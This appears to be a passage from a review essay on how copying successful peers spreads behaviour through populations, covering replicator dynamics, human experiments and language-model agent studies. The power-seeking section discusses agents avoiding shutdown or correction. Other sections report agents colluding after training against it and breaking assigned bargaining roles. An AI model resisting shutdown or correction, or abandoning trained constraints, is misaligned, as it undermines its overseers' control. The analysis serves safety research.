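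Most conflicts between rewards are milder. Suppose a co-player earns points for its own order of five spheres and follows that order perfectly. Ignoring direction, there are 4!/2, or 12, possible orders, and the damage to a learner that follows regardless depends on how many steps the two orders share:

| Steps shared with the learner's order | Number of orders | Follower's points per lap |
|---|---|---|
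| 5 (the same order) | 1 | +5 |
| 3 | 5 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 0 (the anti-expert's order) | 1 | −5 |

If the co-player's order is random, the follower breaks even on average. If the order is random but always different from the learner's, the follower loses a little under half a point per lap. Only one of the 12 orders is wrong at every step, so the anti-expert is a worst case, and results from it overstate what an agent would lose by following a co-player whose goal was unrelated to its own. Breaking even is still a poor result, since a learner with the right order would earn 5 points per lap.

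The balance is also specific to five spheres. Two random orders share a smaller fraction of their steps when the orders are longer, because there are more ways to go wrong. With ten spheres, they share 2.2 of the ten steps on average, and the follower loses about 5.6 points per lap. Following a co-player with an unrelated goal therefore hurts the learner more as the task gets more complicated, even though the co-player has no interest in harming it.

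These figures assume that the learner follows blindly, as the DeepMind agent did. Reinforcement learners have coped with other agents whose rewards differed from their own when the difference was part of their training, as it was for Borsa and colleagues' learner, or when their method allowed for it, as Filos and colleagues' does. Neither result shows how an agent trained only beside experts that shared its reward would behave when it met one that did not. The anti-expert test suggests that it might well keep following.

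A learner that looks for signs of success could detect a mistaken co-player more easily than one with a different reward. If the anti-expert has the same reward as the learner, it is losing points too. Among agents that change colour with their rewards, as they do in Goal Cycle, it would stay red and a selective learner could avoid it. A skilled co-player rewarded for a different order would turn blue because it is succeeding, and a learner that looked for blue agents would choose it. The only warning would then be the learner's own falling score, which the DeepMind agent could observe but did not act on.

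## Why can copying the successful spread harmful behaviour?

An agent that follows a bad guide around the spheres loses points but harms only itself. In a population, every agent that copies a behaviour becomes an example for others, so the behaviour can reach agents that never met the one that started it. A behaviour spreads faster the more its users earn compared with everyone else, so it can spread even if it leaves the whole population worse off.

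### From one copier to a population

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, studied how agents that know very little should choose repeatedly among actions with uncertain payoffs. Between choices, each agent sees the latest action and payoff of one other agent, and it remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower an agent's expected payoff, whatever the actions pay. The best such rule is proportional imitation, in which an agent copies the other agent only if that agent did better, with probability σ times the difference in their payoffs. To keep this probability from exceeding 1, σ is at most 1 divided by the range of possible payoffs.

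We can work out what a population of such agents does by counting encounters. Suppose a share *x* of the agents use behaviour A, which pays π_A, and the rest use B, which pays less, π_B. Each B-user has a probability *x* of observing an A-user, so a share *x*(1 − *x*) of the population sees a reason to switch. Each of these agents switches with probability σ(π_A − π_B), and no A-user switches back. The change in *x* over one round is therefore

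Δ*x* = σ · *x*(1 − *x*) · (π_A − π_B)

If B yields more reward, the same formula gives a negative number and A declines. Biologists call this equation the replicator dynamic, in which successful types become more common because they have more offspring. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes the spread slow at the beginning, when there are few A-users to observe, and at the end, when few B-users remain.

The formula also holds on average if payoffs are random, which is the main advantage of the proportional rule. Suppose A pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while B always pays 0.3. A pays more on average, but B pays more in 60% of comparisons, so agents that always switch to the higher payoff would drift towards B. Under proportional imitation with σ = 1, a B-user that observes an A-user switches with probability 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. An A-user that observes a B-user switches with probability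 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. The difference is 0.10, which equals the difference between the average payoffs, so the population moves towards A.

Schlag proves that the average payoff in such a population rises, and that in a large population most agents end up with the best action that anyone used at the start. The proof assumes that an action's payoff does not depend on what other agents do. The same assumption holds in the two-agent model of Barfuss and colleagues and in the simulations of Rendell and of Ha and Jeong. When Schlag extends his analysis to games between two populations, he proves only that one population's choices improve against the other's current choices. If an agent's choice changes what others earn, the average payoff can fall even though every agent follows the best rule.

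### A shortcut that everyone pays for

Suppose that every agent in a large population earns 1 until a few discover a shortcut. The shortcut gives its user an extra 0.2 but causes damage that falls on all agents alike. If a share *x* of the population uses it, everyone loses 0.5*x*. The payoffs are then

- 1 + 0.2 − 0.5*x* for an agent that takes the shortcut
- 1 − 0.5*x* for an agent that does not

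The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels when one agent compares itself with another, and users are always 0.2 ahead. With σ = 1 and time treated as continuous, the share of users grows at the rate 0.2 · *x*(1 − *x*). The ratio of users to non-users therefore grows by the same percentage in every unit of time. If 1% of agents take the shortcut at the start, the ratio is 1 to 99, and it reaches 1 to 1 after ln(99)/0.2, or about 23 time units.

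| Time | Share using the shortcut | User's payoff | Non-user's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 7% | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 36% | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 23 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 46 | 99% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Once more than 40% of the agents use the shortcut, even its users earn less than everyone did at the start. They still have no reason to stop, because agents that don't use it earn even less. A more accurate success cue would not help, because the agents in this example already see payoffs perfectly, and the behaviour they copy always earns its user more.

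The size of the shared damage does not affect how fast the shortcut spreads. If the damage to everyone were 5*x* instead of 0.5*x*, the shortcut would still reach half the population in 23 time units. It would spread more slowly only if the damage fell more heavily on users than on others, and it would die out if that difference were greater than 0.2. The delivery robot that wears out its own wheels damages itself in this way. Copying can correct that kind of mistake once the worn wheels affect the payoffs other robots see, but it cannot correct damage that everyone shares.

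### When learning alone would have stopped it

In a large population, an agent that learned by trial and error without copying others would also find the shortcut worthwhile. Its own use adds almost nothing to the total damage, so it gains nearly the full 0.2. Copying speeds up the spread here because agents don't have to discover the shortcut for themselves, but trial and error leads to the same outcome.

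In a small group, copying can spread a behaviour that agents learning by trial and error would reject. When one agent in a group of two adopts the same shortcut, half the group is using it and both agents lose 0.25. The first agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0.95, so it would give the shortcut up if it compared its own results before and after. But the other agent now earns only 0.75 and sees that its partner is 0.2 ahead. If it copies the partner, both end up with 0.7.

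The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo analysed a market version of this in 1997. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 1 to make, and the price is 10 minus the total number of units. If each firm makes 3 units, the price is 4 and each earns a profit of 9. One firm then raises its output to 4. The price drops to 3, and the firm's profit falls to 8, but its rival's falls to 6. If the rival copies the more profitable firm, it also makes 4 units, and both earn 4. The process can continue until each firm makes 4.5 units, when the price equals the cost of 1 and neither firm makes a profit. Vega-Redondo showed that if firms copy the most profitable competitor and occasionally try something else at random, they spend nearly all their time at this competitive level in the long run.

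This outcome is bad for the firms but good for their customers, who get more units at a lower price. In the example, buyers gain 22.5 in total and the firms lose 18. Copying can therefore affect a population's own payoffs differently from how it affects everyone else. A group of AI agents that learned from one another to keep prices high could profit at their customers' expense.

### People who look at success

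van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, tested whether attention to success makes people less cooperative. In the first part of the experiment, 200 participants, mostly students, played several games in groups of five, with 20 rounds per game. Before each decision, they could pay a small fee to see up to four pieces of information about the others' last round.

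Of the requests for information, 86.7% followed one of two patterns. Participants looked either at the choices of all four other participants or at the choices and earnings of two of them. Most people kept to one pattern. Of the 145 who asked for information in all three games where their choices affected one another, 69 always favoured information about the others' choices and 23 always favoured information about their success.

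A month later, van den Berg and colleagues invited 160 of the participants back and grouped them by learning style into 16 groups that focused on choices, 8 that focused on success and 8 mixed groups. One of the games was a social dilemma with almost the same structure as the shortcut. A cooperator earned 60*p* − 20 points and a defector earned 60*p*, plus or minus random noise, where *p* is the share of the group that cooperated. Defectors therefore always earned 20 points more on average than cooperators in their group, although everyone earned 40 points if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. In the second part, the payoffs were 1.5 times as large.

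Participants who compared payoffs saw defectors earning 20 points more than cooperators, which exaggerated the benefit of defecting. When one cooperator in a group of five switches to defecting, *p* falls by one fifth and every member loses 12 points. The defector saves 20 points, so it gains only 8, while the other four lose 48 in total.

Groups that focused on success cooperated significantly less than groups that focused on choices, and they earned less as a result. If learning style made no difference, a gap in cooperation this wide would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The mixed groups were in between. In the first round, before anyone had information about the others, the two styles had almost equal cooperation rates of 35.0% and 36.2%. People who looked at success switched to whichever choice had earned others substantially more, and were equally ready to switch from cooperating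 or defecting. This rule favoured neither choice in itself, but the payoffs usually favoured defection, since a defector outscored a cooperator in about three quarters of single comparisons at this level of noise.

The experiment did not assign learning styles at random, so people who look at success may also differ in other ways. To address this, Van den Berg and colleagues simulated simplified versions of the two learning rules and reproduced the difference in cooperation. The groups that focused on choices were also not strictly conformist. A participant who had just cooperated was more likely to continue if others were cooperating, but one who had just defected switched to cooperating 35% of the time regardless of what the others did.

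Cooperation can also decline without any copying. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated what players knew about their own payoffs from what they knew about others' decisions. They attribute the usual decline mainly to players learning which choice earns them more. Players can learn that defection earns more by copying successful players, but in a repeated game they can also learn it from their own payoffs.

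### Rogers' paradox

Copying can fail to benefit a population even if nobody causes damage. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a changing world in which some individuals spend effort finding the best behaviour themselves and others copy. Schlag points out that these copiers cannot see payoffs, so they cannot identify a successful individual.

A numerical example shows how the paradox arises. The right behaviour earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0. Individual learners always find the right behaviour but lose 0.3 in doing so, which leaves them with 0.7. Copiers lose nothing and take the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Each generation, there is a 10% chance that the world changes and makes all old behaviour wrong. A lone copier among individual learners is therefore right 90% of the time and earns 0.9 on average, so copying spreads.

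If a share *s* of the population copies, the probability *q* that a copier is right settles at

*q* = 0.9 · (1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.9*s*)

As *s* grows, copiers increasingly copy other copiers and *q* falls. When about 74% of the population copies, *q* reaches 0.7 and copying stops spreading, because it no longer gives a higher reward than individual learning. Everyone then gets a reward of 0.7, the same as if nobody copied.

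The paradox disappears if copiers can tell when a behaviour has stopped working. Suppose every agent copied first and learned for itself only when the copied behaviour failed, with learning reducing its payoff by 0.3. It would be right every time and would need to learn in just one generation out of ten, so its average payoff would be 0.97. Ha and Jeong's final network followed a similar policy, copying a better solution if it saw one and searching otherwise.

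This remedy works in Rogers' model because the copier is the one harmed by a bad copy. It would not stop the shortcut, which always gives its user a higher payoff than the alternative. The two models also fail for different reasons. Rogers' copiers cannot see payoffs, while the agents in the shortcut example see them accurately but are misled by comparing them.

### When neighbours keep cooperation alive

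So far, every agent has been equally likely to meet every other. If agents interact with and copy only a few neighbours, cooperators can survive by forming clusters. In the standard model, a cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit *b* and loses *c* each time, while a defector does neither. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* explains that the replicator dynamic drives cooperators to extinction in a fully mixed population, but that they can compete when each individual has few ties.

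Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found a simple condition for this in 2006. If every agent has *k* neighbours, cooperation prevails when *b*/*c* is greater than *k*. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* describes how the result depends on the way agents update their behaviour:

- In *death–birth* updating, a random agent drops its behaviour and takes over a neighbour's, with successful neighbours more likely to be the source. Cooperation prevails if *b*/*c* > *k*.
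- In *imitation* updating, the agent may also keep its own behaviour, depending on how well it did. Cooperation prevails if *b*/*c* > *k* + 2.
- In *birth–death* updating, a successful agent passes its behaviour to a random neighbour. Defection always prevails.

A ring of agents, each with two neighbours, shows where these conditions come from. Imagine a row of cooperators next to a row of defectors, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1:

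| Position | Payoff | With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside its row | 2*b* − 2*c* | 8 |
| Cooperator at the boundary | *b* − 2*c* | 3 |
| Defector at the boundary | *b* | 5 |
| Defector inside its row | 0 | 0 |

Under death–birth updating, the cooperator at the boundary compares its two neighbours, a cooperator with a payoff of 8 and a defector with 5, and will probably copy the cooperator. The defector at the boundary compares a cooperator with 3 and a defector with 0, and will probably copy the cooperator too. Both comparisons favour cooperation whenever *b* > 2*c*, which is the condition for two neighbours. Under imitation updating, an agent also considers its own payoff. The defector at the boundary has 5, which makes it more likely to keep defecting, and the requirement for cooperation rises to *b* > 4*c*.

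If agents on the same ring use Schlag's rule and compare themselves with one neighbour at a time, they can change their behaviour only after a comparison across the boundary, where the defector has 5 and the cooperator has 3. The defector earns 2*c* more however large the benefit is, so defection spreads. Limiting each agent to a few neighbours is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation here. Agents also have to compare their neighbours with one another, which lets them notice that a cooperator surrounded by cooperators does best.

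The conditions assume that every agent has the same number of neighbours and that payoffs only weakly influence who copies whom. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) let the number of neighbours vary and find that a lone cooperator is more likely to convert the whole population if it has many neighbours.

Clusters protect cooperators only if the benefits of cooperation, or the harm from its absence, stay local. On the ring, defectors deep inside their row earn nothing because they have only one another to exploit. But the shortcut harms every agent equally, wherever its users are, so a user is still 0.2 ahead of every non-user on any network, and no pattern of ties would stop the shortcut from spreading. Networks should therefore help against local harms, such as one agent taking a neighbour's resources, but not against shared harms, such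 as a general loss of trust.

### A population with mixed moral rewards

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) simulated reinforcement learning agents that were rewarded for different things. Each agent learned from its own rewards by Q-learning, not by copying, and could see the others' last actions but not their rewards. The experiment still shows which agents would look successful in a population with different aims.

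Tennant and colleagues studied populations of 16 learning agents. In each round, every agent chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a defector facing a cooperator got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Selfish agents learned from these points. Eight other types learned from a moral reward instead. For example, the utilitarian type received the sum of both players' points, and the norm-following type was penalised 5 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in its previous game. Four types were antisocial, including one rewarded for every defection. The study compared nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one of every other type, over 30,000 rounds and 20 runs.

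Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, in populations where most agents were utilitarian or kind. Selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more points from the game than prosocial agents, probably by exploiting them. Norm-followers earned the fewest points, partly because they came to choose partners that defected. Their reward penalised them only for defecting against a cooperator, and they could avoid that risk by playing with agents that never cooperated. The defectors also sought out norm-followers, and no agent in the population penalised the defectors for it.

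If a newcomer to this population copied whichever agent had the most points, it would usually copy an exploiter. This is an inference from the scores, since no agent in the simulation could copy others this way. Norm-followers often did well by their own reward, so a newcomer that could see moral rewards instead of points might choose a different agent to copy. Developers who choose which score their agents can see are in effect deciding which agents get copied.

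The mix of agents also affected the results. Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in most populations, but they cooperated close to 40% of the time where the majority were rewarded for equal outcomes. Tennant and colleagues attribute this change to the other agents in the population. If the agents could also have copied one another, the selfish agents' more cooperative strategy might have spread, or the exploiters' lead might have moved everyone towards defection.

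### Would power-seeking spread by imitation?

In 2022, Farlow, Rush and Ceruti applied the idea of spread by imitation directly to misaligned AI. Their argument, in the last of three posts known as *Machines vs Memes*, concerns power-seeking agents, meaning agents that act so as to keep more options open for the future. Such an agent might avoid being switched off or refuse correction. The argument has four steps:

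1. An observer imitates a trajectory if it can map the trajectory onto its own situation and expects it to bring high reward by its own standard.
2. Reinforcement learning agents come to imitate in this way under mild conditions.
3. A power-seeking agent can follow more trajectories than other agents, so an observer is more likely to find one that it can map onto its own situation.
4. These trajectories lead away from final states such as being switched off. The observer therefore picks up the same tendency and passes it on, even if the original agent has gone.

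The argument's definition of imitation is reasonable, and it fits agents such as the novices in Goal Cycle, which followed experts because this brought them reward. The claim that copying arises under mild conditions is weaker. Farlow and colleagues base it on DeepMind's sphere agent, which learned to copy only with an added attention loss, and learners in Multi-Agent Craftax did not copy even with a similar loss. Agents in some simpler tasks need no such loss, but copying does not always appear when several agents share a world and a reward.

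The argument is also weak because what a power-seeking agent *could* do differs from what an observer sees. An agent with a hundred open options still follows one trajectory at a time, and it may keep its options open by doing very little. A better reason to expect observers to see a lot of a power-seeking agent is that it lasts longer. If one agent runs for 1,000 steps because it avoids being switched off, and another stops after 100, a newcomer watching both will see ten times as many steps from the first.

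The largest gap is that Farlow and colleagues, as they acknowledge, set reward functions aside when they compare how easily an observer could imitate the two agents. By their own definition, an observer imitates only what it expects to be rewarding for itself. An agent that earns its reward by reaching the exit of a maze, where the episode ends, would lose reward by copying an agent that avoids endings. Power-seeking behaviour will therefore spread by success-based copying only if it gives the copier a visible advantage in the task, and having more options is not enough by itself. Some power-seeking behaviour plausibly does give such an advantage, since extra resources or a longer running time are useful for many different aims. In those cases, as in the shortcut example, the behaviour could spread even if it harmed everyone.

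A *goal* is also unlikely to spread this way. An observer that copies a trajectory picks up a tactic, such as blocking the corridor to its off switch, but its reward does not change. It may drop the tactic if the tactic stops earning reward, but this does not always happen, as the sphere agent showed when it kept following an anti-expert. If the observer's weights are fixed, the tactic also disappears when its memory is reset, unless another agent has already copied it.

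A tactic could become more lasting in two ways. If training continues while the tactic earns reward, the changes to the agent's weights could make it a general habit that the agent applies in new situations. The agent's own reward would then maintain the behaviour, and the co-player would only have supplied the first example. Alternatively, developers could copy a high-scoring agent's weights into other agents, which would also copy any power-seeking disposition. Copying weights can spread behaviour without an observer, a mapping between trajectories or a capacity to imitate, so this risk is more direct than the one Farlow and colleagues describe.

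A tactic can do damage without any goal behind it, as the shortcut does. Farlow and colleagues offer no experiment, and their premises are far too weak to support their conclusion that power-seeking would probably spread to every agent. They do support the narrower claim that if a harmful tactic visibly earns high rewards, agents that copy success can spread it through a population whose members never had a harmful aim. Experiments with language-model agents can test that claim more directly, because those agents can read one another's actions and rewards.

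## Do language-model agents copy successful peers into misconduct?

Language-model agents copy one another by reading text, while their weights stay fixed. Before each decision, an agent reads a record of what others did and how it turned out. Its own choice is then added to the record, which every agent reads before the next decision. If the record shows that others benefited from breaking a rule, the agent may break it too.

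Jha and colleagues found that language models use such information well. It is harder to show that models also copy successful peers whose behavior developers have trained them to avoid.

### Eight agents and a threshold

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested this with eight copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In each of three rounds, the agents decided simultaneously whether to collude. Collusion succeeded if the number of colluders reached a threshold, set at 2, 4, 6 or 8. Each agent started with one unit of capital. A successful round multiplied a colluder's capital by 1.2 and a failed one multiplied it by 0.8, while an agent that stayed out of a failed attempt kept its capital. All agents then saw what the others had chosen and whether the collusion had succeeded.

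Before the game, Han and colleagues trained two versions of the model to stay out of collusion, using 350 decisions from seven hand-written games. One was trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. The other was trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model answer the same prompt several times and favours the highest-scoring answers. Staying out scored 1.0 and colluding scored 0.1.

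At a threshold of 4, the original model began with a collusion rate of 76.8%. DPO cut this to 57.1% and GRPO to 35.7%, but collusion rose again over the following rounds. At thresholds of 6 and 8, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to nearly zero by the last round.

The three percentages equal 43, 32 and 20 out of 56, which is the number of choices that one run of eight agents in each of the seven games would produce. If that was the sample, the reduction with GRPO is far too large to be due to chance, but a reduction as large as DPO's would occur by chance a few times in a hundred. The results for later rounds are less certain, because agents in a group react to the same history and there may have been only seven groups per condition.

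Whether the agents did anything wrong is also debatable. In the prompt that Han and colleagues print, "colluding" means investing in a shared pool rather than keeping one's money. In another game, it means sharing information. The printed prompt doesn't forbid investing, and nobody suffers if the investment succeeds. The behaviour is misaligned only because the developers had trained the model against it. The experiment therefore tests how long a trained preference lasts once experience contradicts it. That is relevant to safety, but it is quite different from testing whether an agent would commit fraud because it saw a peer profit from it.

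### Copying success or responding to the odds

The agents may not have been copying at all. Suppose that staying out always leaves an agent's capital unchanged, and that collusion succeeds with probability *p* if the agent joins. Joining then multiplies its capital on average by

1.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 + 0.4*p*

which is more than 1 whenever *p* is above 0.5. An agent that has just seen collusion succeed has good reason to raise its estimate of *p*. It may then join because the odds have improved, without paying any attention to which agents earned the most.

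The odds depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 4, an agent that joins needs at least three of the other seven to join too. The table shows *p* assuming each of the others joins independently with the same probability, and its three rows use the starting rates for a threshold of 4.

| Chance that each other agent joins | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 6 | Threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
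| 36% (GRPO) | 95% | 48% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 57% (DPO) | over 99% | 87% | 36% | 2% |
| 77% (original model) | over 99% | 99% | 79% | 16% |

At a threshold of 4, an agent in the GRPO group starts just below the break-even point, so a single success could make joining worthwhile. At a threshold of 8, joining has a negative expected payoff in every row. Agents that only estimated their chances would therefore produce much the same pattern that Han and colleagues observed.

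Han and colleagues also varied the payoffs, lowering the break-even point from 80% to 20%. This made little difference except in borderline cases. At a threshold of 6, for example, collusion in the original model rose only with the most generous payoffs. These results are also compatible with agents responding to the odds, because the exact break-even point hardly matters when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

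In one group of eight GRPO-trained agents, for example, five shared information in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Two agents that had not shared at first noted in their written reasoning that five had, and that reasoning included the suggestion that others might be "thinking the same". Here the agents were predicting what the group would do rather than comparing what each agent had earned, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced its choice. The group was also unusual, because if each agent shared with a probability of 36%, only about one group in nine would start with five or more sharing.

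Under the rules in the printed prompt, if enough agents invest, everyone's capital grows by a factor of 1.2, including that of agents that kept their money. An investor never earns more than a keeper in the same round, so keepers have no more successful investor to copy. The 50% rule doesn't apply either. Investing earns an agent 0.2 more than keeping if its own investment is the one that reaches the threshold, and 0.2 less if the group still falls short. It makes no difference if enough others invest anyway, so an agent that joined seven investors at a threshold of 4 would gain nothing by it. However, the main text mentions the factor of 1.2 only for colluders, so the 50% rule may still be correct for some of the games.

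A control condition could separate copying from a response to the odds. Researchers could let a random draw with a stated 60% chance decide whether collusion succeeds, so that peers' choices no longer affect it. Some agents would read a record in which colluders had earned more than the rest, and others a record in which they had earned less. Agents that respond only to the odds should behave the same in both cases, whereas agents that copy success should collude more after reading the first record. Researchers could also tell a lone agent, with no record of peers, that the chance of success had risen from 40% to 80%. If its collusion rate rose as much as the rate in the groups, the peers' example would have had no additional effect.

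Another of Han and colleagues' experiments shows that agents can change their behaviour without peers to copy. Agents working alone solved easy maths problems before hard ones, and could either use a programming tool for 0.7 units or reason without it for 0.2. Training with GRPO had rewarded the model for using the tool. When there were no easy problems first, the agent used the tool on 57.3% of the hard problems and got 59.2% of them right. After the longest run of easy problems, these figures fell to 17.2% and 45.2%. The agent's own record of success without the tool was enough to override its training, so a similar change in a group is not by itself evidence of copying.

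### Bargaining with visible rewards

In a third experiment, Han and colleagues did show agents what their peers had earned. Eight agents bargained over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit. Some represented businesses that wanted it higher, and the rest represented residents who wanted it lower. In each of six rounds, the agents proposed a number and scored one another's proposals, and proposals with higher scores carried more weight. They then read what each peer had proposed and what reward it got.

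An agent is rewarded if the number moves in the direction it proposed and penalized if it moves the other way. An agent in the minority can therefore earn more by proposing the opposite of what its side wants. Han and colleagues counted such proposals as violations, along with any proposal to leave the number unchanged.

Violations increased over the rounds with GPT-4.1-mini and with the original model, here the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Most of Qwen's increase came right after the first round, while the GPT models usually kept to their roles until about the third round. Violations were most common when one side had only one agent. They stayed low throughout with a version of Qwen trained with DPO.

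This is a better test of success-based copying than the collusion game, and training held up better in it. This may be because Han and colleagues collected training examples from every round of play, so the model had practised keeping to its role after reading about its peers. The result also weakens their general conclusion that current training methods offer only limited protection. The test still does not isolate copying, because agents in the minority could also learn from their own negative rewards.

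### Users who copy better-paid users

People may do the copying themselves when they choose an AI assistant. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each pick one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish. The model writes a strategy that fits the attitude, first in ordinary language and then as a program that plays for the user. The programs run without further calls to the model, so it is practical to have hundreds play together.

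The users' programs play three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the *public goods game*, a player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the group.
- In the *collective risk dilemma*, a player keeps one unit or gives it up to prevent a disaster. If at least half the group contributes, everyone receives two units.
- In the *common pool resource* game, a player harvests a shared stock moderately or intensively. What remains grows back, but if everyone harvests intensively in the same round, the stock is gone for good.

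After four games, each user compares payoffs with another user chosen at random and adopts that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(π_other − π_own)))

where the payoffs π lie between 0 and 1. Two users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, and even the largest possible gap changes this only to 73% in one direction and 27% in the other. If one user leads by 0.1, the other copies it with a probability of 52.5%, while the leader copies the other with a probability of 47.5%. Applied to a whole population, this works much like the equation for payoff-based copying in the previous section. If the lead persisted for 100 generations, the ratio of better-paid to worse-paid users would grow more than a hundredfold.

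Willis and colleagues ran each simulation for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes of model or attitude, and repeated it 100 times. The table shows where the populations settled. Welfare is 0% for the worst total payoff possible in a game and 100% for the best.

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective assistant | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
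| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish assistants took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. By the end, 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk dilemma had GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish attitude. Small groups did much better, except that few users kept a collective assistant in the collective risk dilemma.

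Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. A group of four is more likely than a larger one to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and its members then earn enough for others to copy them. But the results barely changed when the researchers averaged out such lucky groupings by letting each user play 16 games per generation instead of four. Another possible explanation for the public goods game is that contributors lose less in small groups. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Many of the programs also cooperate only if enough others do, and one player's choice has more influence on three partners than on 63.

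Willis and colleagues impose the copying rule on the users, not on the language models, which never see their peers or decide to copy. The results therefore show what would happen if people chose assistants this way. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that real users may stick with a familiar brand or avoid the trouble of switching. A selfish assistant is also doing what its user asked, so it harms the group without being misaligned with its user. Copying spreads users' instructions through the population, and the outcome can be bad even if every assistant follows its instructions faithfully.

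### Strategies inherited from top earners

Copying top earners can also increase cooperation. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had 12 agents play a donor game, starting with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the agents formed pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice the amount. No pair met twice, so recipients could not repay their donors. But donors could see how recipients had treated others, and could refuse to give to ungenerous ones. After the last round, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

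Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations and earned more. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, while GPT-4o agents became less trusting and cooperated less. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents pay to punish others, Claude's populations did even better, but the other two models did not benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the agents' initial strategies.

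Claude's strategies penalised free-riders in increasingly elaborate ways. Under some of them, donors considered both how a recipient had treated others and how those others had behaved. If enough donors penalise free-riders, a free-rider receives less and is less likely to finish in the richer half. The same selection process that favours selfishness when free-riders go unpunished can then favour cooperation.

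Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is now of historical interest. The more recent *CoopEval* (2026) examines how mixed societies of language models evolve as they adapt towards better-performing agents.

As Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge, the design also doesn't separate the effect of selecting top earners from the effect of rewriting strategies, which matters for any experiment of this kind. A model that reads a few strategies and writes a new one may tend to make it more generous, whichever agents the strategies came from, so cooperation could rise even without selection. A control in which a random half of the agents survives would show how much of the change comes from rewriting alone.

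*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in a different setting. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each question. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it pays a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, it pays 1 unit for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) it writes. When an agent goes bankrupt, the experimenters replace it with a new one whose system prompt is a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the control condition, there is no money, and each round the experimenters replace two random agents with new ones whose prompts are reworded copies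 of those of random others.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts told the model to work silently and show no steps. Accuracy fell sharply, even though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Prompts that cut the reasoning lasted longer and so were copied more often. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from the same original prompt. The success cue left something out, as it did with the delivery robot whose fast times hid its worn wheels.

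The control condition shows why the missing comparison in the donor game matters. In that condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% after rewording alone. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, but rewording may also account for about half of the improvement in the market that fined wrong answers.

In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the market copied the profitable prompts, much as developers copy the weights of a high-scoring network. The agents could not have been copying deliberately, because they never saw one another and nobody told them how the market worked or how well they had done. An unhelpful behaviour can therefore take over a population of language-model agents without any of them watching a peer, as long as somebody keeps reusing whatever earned the most.

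### Agents that recognise the experiment

Critics argue that many results from simulated societies come from the design of the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examined 576 studies against six requirements, including that agents interact directly, that prompts do not steer them towards the result, and that they do not know what the experiment is about. Of these studies, 91.1% failed at least one requirement and 2.4% clearly met all six. Six recent models, given the instructions from these studies, identified the purpose of the experiment in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 84% of cases involving cooperation games and similar strategic games.

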